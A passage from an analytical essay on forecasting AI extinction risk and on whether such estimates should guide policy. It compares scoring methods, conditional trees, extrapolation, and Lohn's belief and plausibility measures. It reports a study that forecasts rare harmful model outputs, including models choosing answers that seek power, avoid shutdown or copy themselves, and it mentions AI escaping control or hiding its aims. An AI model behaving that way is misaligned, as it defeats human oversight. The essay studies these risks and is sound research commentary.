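Suppose the real chance of a "yes" is 40%, halfway between the two forecasts. The concerned forecaster will end up at 19% on average and the sceptic at 0.19%, which closes 5% of the gap. Almost all of the narrowing comes from the concerned forecaster, because even a large proportional change in the sceptic's view is only a fraction of a percentage point.

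The result also depends on whether we measure disagreement in percentage points or as a ratio. After a "yes" in this example, the gap between the two forecasts widens from 19.9 to 21.6 percentage points, but the ratio between them falls from 167 to 55 because the sceptic's estimate more than triples. A figure of 5% measured in percentage points may therefore understate how much sceptics could learn from a crux.

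The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects or from most measures of its abilities. That fits the earlier estimate from the XPT that the arrival of advanced AI explained only a small part of the disagreement. Here the groups hardly disagreed about its arrival. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

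Much of their disagreement was about speed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle which date is closer to the truth.

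One crux that both groups found highly informative was whether their peers would change their minds. People can reasonably treat their peers' opinions as evidence, but they learn nothing about AI if everyone is waiting for others to change their minds first.

The study did not settle how the effects of its cruxes combine. If METR found one dangerous ability, it would probably find others, so we can't simply add up the effects of several questions. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute used AI experts' forecasts to build conditional trees, which address this problem. A conditional tree starts with one question and branches according to the answer. Each branch leads to another question and ends in a forecast of the final outcome.

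For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that testers find a dangerous ability by 2030 and, if they do, a 25% chance that an AI system then uses it outside a test. The forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if both things happen, 15% if only the first does, and 5% if neither does. The overall risk is then

0.4 × (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 15%) + 0.6 × 5% = 10.5%.

By 2030, we could score the forecasts of the first two events and would know which of the three risk estimates the forecaster ought to hold. A tree commits people in advance to how they will respond to evidence, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the risk estimates of 30%, 15% and 5% would remain untested, and they matter most. Trees also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions in a row have 1,024 possible paths, and few people could forecast each one carefully.

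### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so the organisers can pay them as soon as everyone has submitted, without waiting for the questions to resolve. The XPT used it for forecasts about years after 2030.

The idea is that if other people are working hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that researchers tested the method in real-world settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, and found its forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. This suggests that people will make an effort even when nobody scores them against the outcome.

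Narayanan and Kapoor say this result assumes that forecasters who make more effort get closer to the truth, and that they have no better way than this to predict what others will say. They doubt the first assumption for AI risk, because they see little evidence for hard-working forecasters to find. They think the second has become less plausible since the XPT published its medians. A participant in a new tournament could start from the old median, make a small adjustment and expect to do well. Forecasts might then grow more alike from one tournament to the next without anyone learning anything.

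This is a weakness in the incentives. A forecaster who expects everyone else to say 3% scores best by saying 3% too, whatever they believe, and the same would be true of 0.3% or 30%. Honest forecasting can be a stable outcome, but so can agreement on any well-known number. Organisers might reduce the problem by asking new questions whose medians nobody has seen, though participants could still guess the medians from answers to similar questions.

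Reciprocal scoring also can't show which of two disagreeing groups is closer to the truth. Someone who correctly predicted that the median superforecaster would say 0.38% and the median AI expert 3% would earn a perfect score, whichever figure was more accurate. The method can encourage careful forecasts, but it can't supply the missing track record.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Scientists can estimate the risk of some disasters without judging forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises. They can extend this relationship to impacts much larger than any on record. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how much energy it would take to raise enough dust to darken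 the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed relationship between energy and frequency, as an invented example shows. Suppose impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy. An impact with a million times the energy of those we can count is then 8⁶, or about 262,000, times rarer. If the correct factor were ten, it would be a million times rarer, and our estimate would be wrong by a factor of about four. That error is modest compared with the disagreements over AI, but the calculation assumes that the same pattern holds across the whole range. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem implies that scores can't confirm that assumption about the far tail, so we need physics or some other good reason to believe it.

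AI developers have tried a similar extrapolation for rare failures of language models. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly at least once in a billion conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such failures from tests in which none occurred.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that language model outputs are generated by random sampling. This lets researchers measure the chance that a request will produce a harmful answer, even if it has never done so. Most requests have a tiny chance and a few have a much larger one. The method takes the ten riskiest requests in a test, fits a curve to show how the highest risk grows with the number of requests, and extends the curve to larger numbers of requests.

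Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the relationship that Jones and colleagues use, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 4.5 for 10,000 requests and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would have a chance of about 1 in 2,400.

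A measured probability is informative even when no event occurs, so it avoids the limit that the number of events places on an ordinary track record. The Shuttle's damaged booster seals were a similar kind of evidence for engineers.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against tests up to a thousand times larger. They predicted how likely the riskiest request was to elicit a particular answer about a dangerous chemical or biological substance, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest.

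They also asked models multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set each model's role. They then forecast how often those instructions would lead a model to choose the bad answer, using only tests in which none of them had done so. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, and the simpler method's by a factor of more than 10,000.

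The results are good enough to help a company decide whether to release a model. But a forecast based on ten requests depends heavily on which ten are in the test, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does elsewhere. Jones and colleagues also drew their small and large sets of requests from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful answers change their requests when the first ones fail.

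That last limitation is much more serious for existential risk. A forecast of AI takeover has to cover more capable future systems in situations that nobody has tested, so the source of the data will change. Even with a perfect forecast of how often models misbehave, nobody would have a way to calculate how much misbehaviour, by how capable a system, would cause human extinction. For asteroids, scientists know roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

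## What the limit means for using AI risk estimates in policy

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI long before anyone can score a forecast for 2100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of extinction should not guide those decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of such forecasts, but not to academics making them or companies using them. The difficulty of scoring forecasts is only part of their argument.

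### The argument and its premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public a justification that people can examine.
2. Nobody can derive the probability of extinction from past cases, because AI extinction has no suitable reference class.
3. Nobody can derive it from a theory either.
4. A forecaster who can offer neither kind of support can't fall back on a good track record.
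5. So these estimates should not drive restrictive policy.

The demand for justification comes from political philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run. The people and companies who would lose access could fairly ask for a justification.

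They use a Sherlock Holmes story to show what a theory would have to provide. Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI like that. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but this gives no information about whether people would lose control of it.

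Only the premise about track records depends on scoring, and that premise also has other support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction is too unlike elections or benchmarks for forecasting skill to carry over. Someone who accepts this can ignore the calculation about F and G and still reach their conclusion. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on thousands of rare events would need some reason to think AI extinction resembles those events. Cutting the required record from a trillion questions to about a thousand rare ones therefore weakens the policy argument only slightly.

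This is a bigger problem for the separate claim that published estimates are probably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor list several likely sources of upward bias. For instance, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who work on AI safety now use a high P(doom) to signal their commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a similar bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but that scoring would never expose this one. By contrast, they consider scoring extremely sensitive to underestimates of rare risks. However, scoring forecasts on about a thousand rare questions could expose a general habit of overestimating, and an underestimate is heavily penalized only if the event happens.

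They also rely on track records themselves. They write that if we give the XPT's numbers any weight, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. That research was about other subjects, and the two groups have since been almost equally accurate on the XPT's first 38 questions.

### What numbers can do without a track record

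Hickman (2024), then a product manager at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even when nobody can certify them. Hickman points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but with words like "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently.

Numbers can also confuse people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. But their remark, if anything, supports Hickman's case, because they needed a number to explain how far their view was from Khan's.

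In Hickman's main example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a risk of one in a thousand, amounts to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's present estimate. To be consistent, the sceptic must either move to one in 10,000 at most after an attack or raise their present estimate. The worried person's numbers are consistent as long as their estimate falls to 9.2% if there is no attack. The sceptic's inconsistency was probably accidental (Hickman calls the thousandfold move a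 tenfold one), but it is a fairly good argument for giving numbers, because nobody could have found the problem if the sceptic had only said "I'd be more concerned".

Numerical forecasts also make changes in opinion easier to see. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. A similar series of forecasts on AI risk could show that forecasters were growing more worried, even if the probabilities themselves were badly wrong.

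Hickman's last argument is that if the pace of AI progress repeatedly surprises someone, we should be less inclined to trust them when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones can help policymakers, because such events are neither unique nor rare and a record of forecasting them is informative. But the XPT showed that most of the disagreement about extinction concerns what happens after the milestones.

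These replies give policymakers good reasons to ask for probabilities, but they don't meet the demand for justification. A company that has to withdraw a product because of a 10% forecast will not be satisfied to hear that the forecaster's views are precise and consistent.

### Who has to prove what

One reader commented under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to ask how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it. Forecaster B's estimate of one in a million also has no reference class, theory or relevant record to support it.

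They place the burden of proof on high estimates because people use those to argue for policies that restrict freedom. If anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, they would want the same scrutiny for those. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes a similar position. It mentions the UK's 2023 AI summit and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at existential risk, and argues that so much official concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument.

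This is a reasonable rule for bans, because their harms are immediate and fairly certain and usually fall on people who have done nothing wrong. But the rule only assigns the burden of proof. If the advocates of a ban fail to meet it, we have not learned that the risk is one in a million, and a government would be wrong to cut its spending on AI safety research for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restrictions would increase the risk. Hickman asks "by how much?", and their claim needs evidence too.

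The burden of proof should also depend on the policy proposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing rules on transparency and accountability because they are "not evidence-based" is counterproductive. Such rules are one way to get the evidence. The paper also quotes an article by seventeen authors that asks for a high standard of evidence only where policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, which would not include a duty to report accidents.

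Waiting for evidence can be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" over loss of control. Early preparations will be wasted if the risk never materialises, but if AI progresses extremely fast and systems commonly hide their real aims, there may not be time to prepare once the risk is clear. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that concrete evidence may come too late, but the burden-of-proof rule doesn't address this.

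Some lawyers would instead treat the lack of a credible probability as a reason to regulate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is meant for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. But nobody can assign a credible probability to an alien invasion either, so the principle needs some test for which catastrophes to take seriously. Applying that test would again require arguing about evidence.

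Narayanan and Kapoor gave a more detailed version of their rule in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

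This version is better because it allows for degrees, but it gives less reason to oppose restrictions than the original. The essay is mostly about misuse, where a criminal does the harm and restrictions on AI companies burden someone other than the criminal. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the developer would be directly responsible, and a law passed to prevent that would not bypass the legislature. The law would still be precautionary, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's test it would need a stronger case than an ordinary law, though not as strong a case as an emergency order against open models.

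### Eighty million deaths or eight thousand

Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people. Forecaster A's estimate of 1% then implies 80 million expected deaths, and forecaster B's estimate of one in a million implies 8,000. Yet if either estimate is right, the other forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by just under 0.0001 per question.

The mismatch arises because a score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so it would be the same if the question were about a minor road closure. We could multiply each question's score by the number of lives at stake and still have a proper rule, but this would multiply the effects of luck by the same amount. If all the questions had equal stakes, we would need exactly as many questions as before.

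High stakes make it valuable to know which forecaster is right, but they aren't evidence for either one. Playing safe doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who is 99% sure that B is right, and gives A's figure the remaining 1%, should expect about 808,000 deaths, roughly a hundred times as many as B does. Nearly all of that total comes from the 1% weight on A, and we can't tell from any record whether the weight should be 1%, 10% or 0.01%.

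Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If we count everyone who might ever live as a victim of extinction, almost any probability above zero makes preventing it the top priority. They add that the policy implications would be drastic even if we counted only the billions alive today and put the risk at 1%. They therefore want to see a method behind any estimate of the risk.

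Expected deaths also differ from the deaths that a policy would prevent. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. The arithmetic is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but a reduction that large is possible only if the risk is at least that large. If B is right, eliminating the risk completely would save 8,000 expected lives, a thousandth of Gowers's figure.

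Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that a forecast may already account for people's efforts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers might give a low chance of an asteroid killing everyone because they expect us to deflect it, and it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the chance was low. A low P(doom) could likewise depend on efforts to prevent the disaster. To evaluate a policy, we need one forecast of the risk with the policy and another without it, and at most one of them can resolve.

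### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show a policymaker how much the forecaster knows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests replacing or supplementing it with measures that do. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die. They have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Because they know of one star, they are 1/6 certain that a star will come up, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A third of the sides they have seen have stars, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3.

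Lohn divides a person's view of AI risk into three parts that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). Lohn invented the figures in the table. The last two rows could describe a worried group and a sceptical one.

| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
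|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The first two people would both say 25%, but the first claims to know all there is to know and the second almost nothing. If the second person found slight new evidence for catastrophe, enough to move 0.001 from ignorance to C, their probability would jump from 25% to 40%, which makes it a shaky basis for a ban. The last two people's probabilities differ by a factor of 250, although they see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They differ because the sceptic sees far more evidence against one, so a useful discussion between them would start with that evidence.

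Lohn also works out how to combine the views of two independent experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. Suppose they put their remaining 85% and 80% on no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is contradiction. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the other weights to total 1, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

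If the experts are instead ignorant about the rest, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32% under either rule, and the Plausibility is 100%. The same two opening statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and how the analyst combines their statements. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that these figures are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities.

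Scores can't distinguish the first two people in the table, because any rule based on the outcome gives the same incentives to people with the same overall probability.

Plausibility is also high for almost anything we know little about. Lohn expects this could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI and lead to more aggressive policy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat the same ignorance as a reason for restraint. Belief and Plausibility do not settle which response is right. The most useful part of the brief is probably its simplest proposal, that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those answers would be much closer than a figure of 25% alone to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want.

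*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) goes further and assigns no probability. It rates how plausible a risk is by the quality of the evidence and whether that evidence supports or counts against the risk. Where the evidence is weak, it recommends policies that would produce more evidence, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

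### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks, "what range?" For any given policy, we can calculate the lowest risk at which it is worthwhile. We take the number of lives the policy would lose, for example by delaying new medicines, and subtract any it would save for reasons unrelated to AI extinction. We then divide the result by the product of eight billion and the share of the extinction risk that the policy removes. The figures below are invented.

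| Policy | Cost in lives | Lives saved in other ways | Share of extinction risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2% | Any level |
| Incident reporting and outside audits | 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| A long halt to AI development | 20 million | 0 | 50% | 0.5% |

On these figures, DNA screening is worthwhile whoever is right. Reporting and audits are worthwhile at both of the XPT's medians for 2100 (3% and 0.38%), but not at one in a million. The halt is the only policy whose worth depends on whether the experts' or the superforecasters' median is right. Unfortunately, we most need an accurate estimate for the expensive policies, where the public is also most entitled to a justification. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no estimate of P(doom) could justify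 the halt, because the share of the risk it removes would be negative.

The real policies they favour are meant to be like DNA screening. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group these policies under resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They recommend using AI to find security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do, paying experts who report such holes, and tracking dangerous biological materials. They think resilience is more dependable than trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones, though they concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

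Such measures should also hinder an AI system that tried to break into computers or make a pathogen on its own, although nobody knows by how much. But a policy that is sensible at every level of risk may still be far too weak if the risk is high. If the experts' 3% is right, the screening in the table would reduce it to 2.94%, leaving 235 million expected deaths. Even if governments adopt every policy of this kind, they will still have to decide about the expensive ones.

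### Kapoor and Narayanan's position in November 2026

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had moved from criticising forecasts to proposing a broader alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk.

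Kapoor and Narayanan most recently stated their view on 10 November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and this slower change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences in which aligning AI with human aims is only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and think it must become central.

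Kapoor and colleagues place this view between two others. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Others want to fit AI into existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own progress, and they want early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Their approach is close to what Hickman recommends, since she thinks much of the value of forecasting extinction comes from identifying what would happen before it.

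A policy of watching and adapting doesn't require a probability of extinction, but it does depend on a forecast that organisations and institutions will slow AI's effects. If they do, governments will have time to notice a warning and build up resilience before the worst dangers arrive. The policy could fail badly if they don't. This forecast should become easier to check within a few years, unlike a forecast of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2100.
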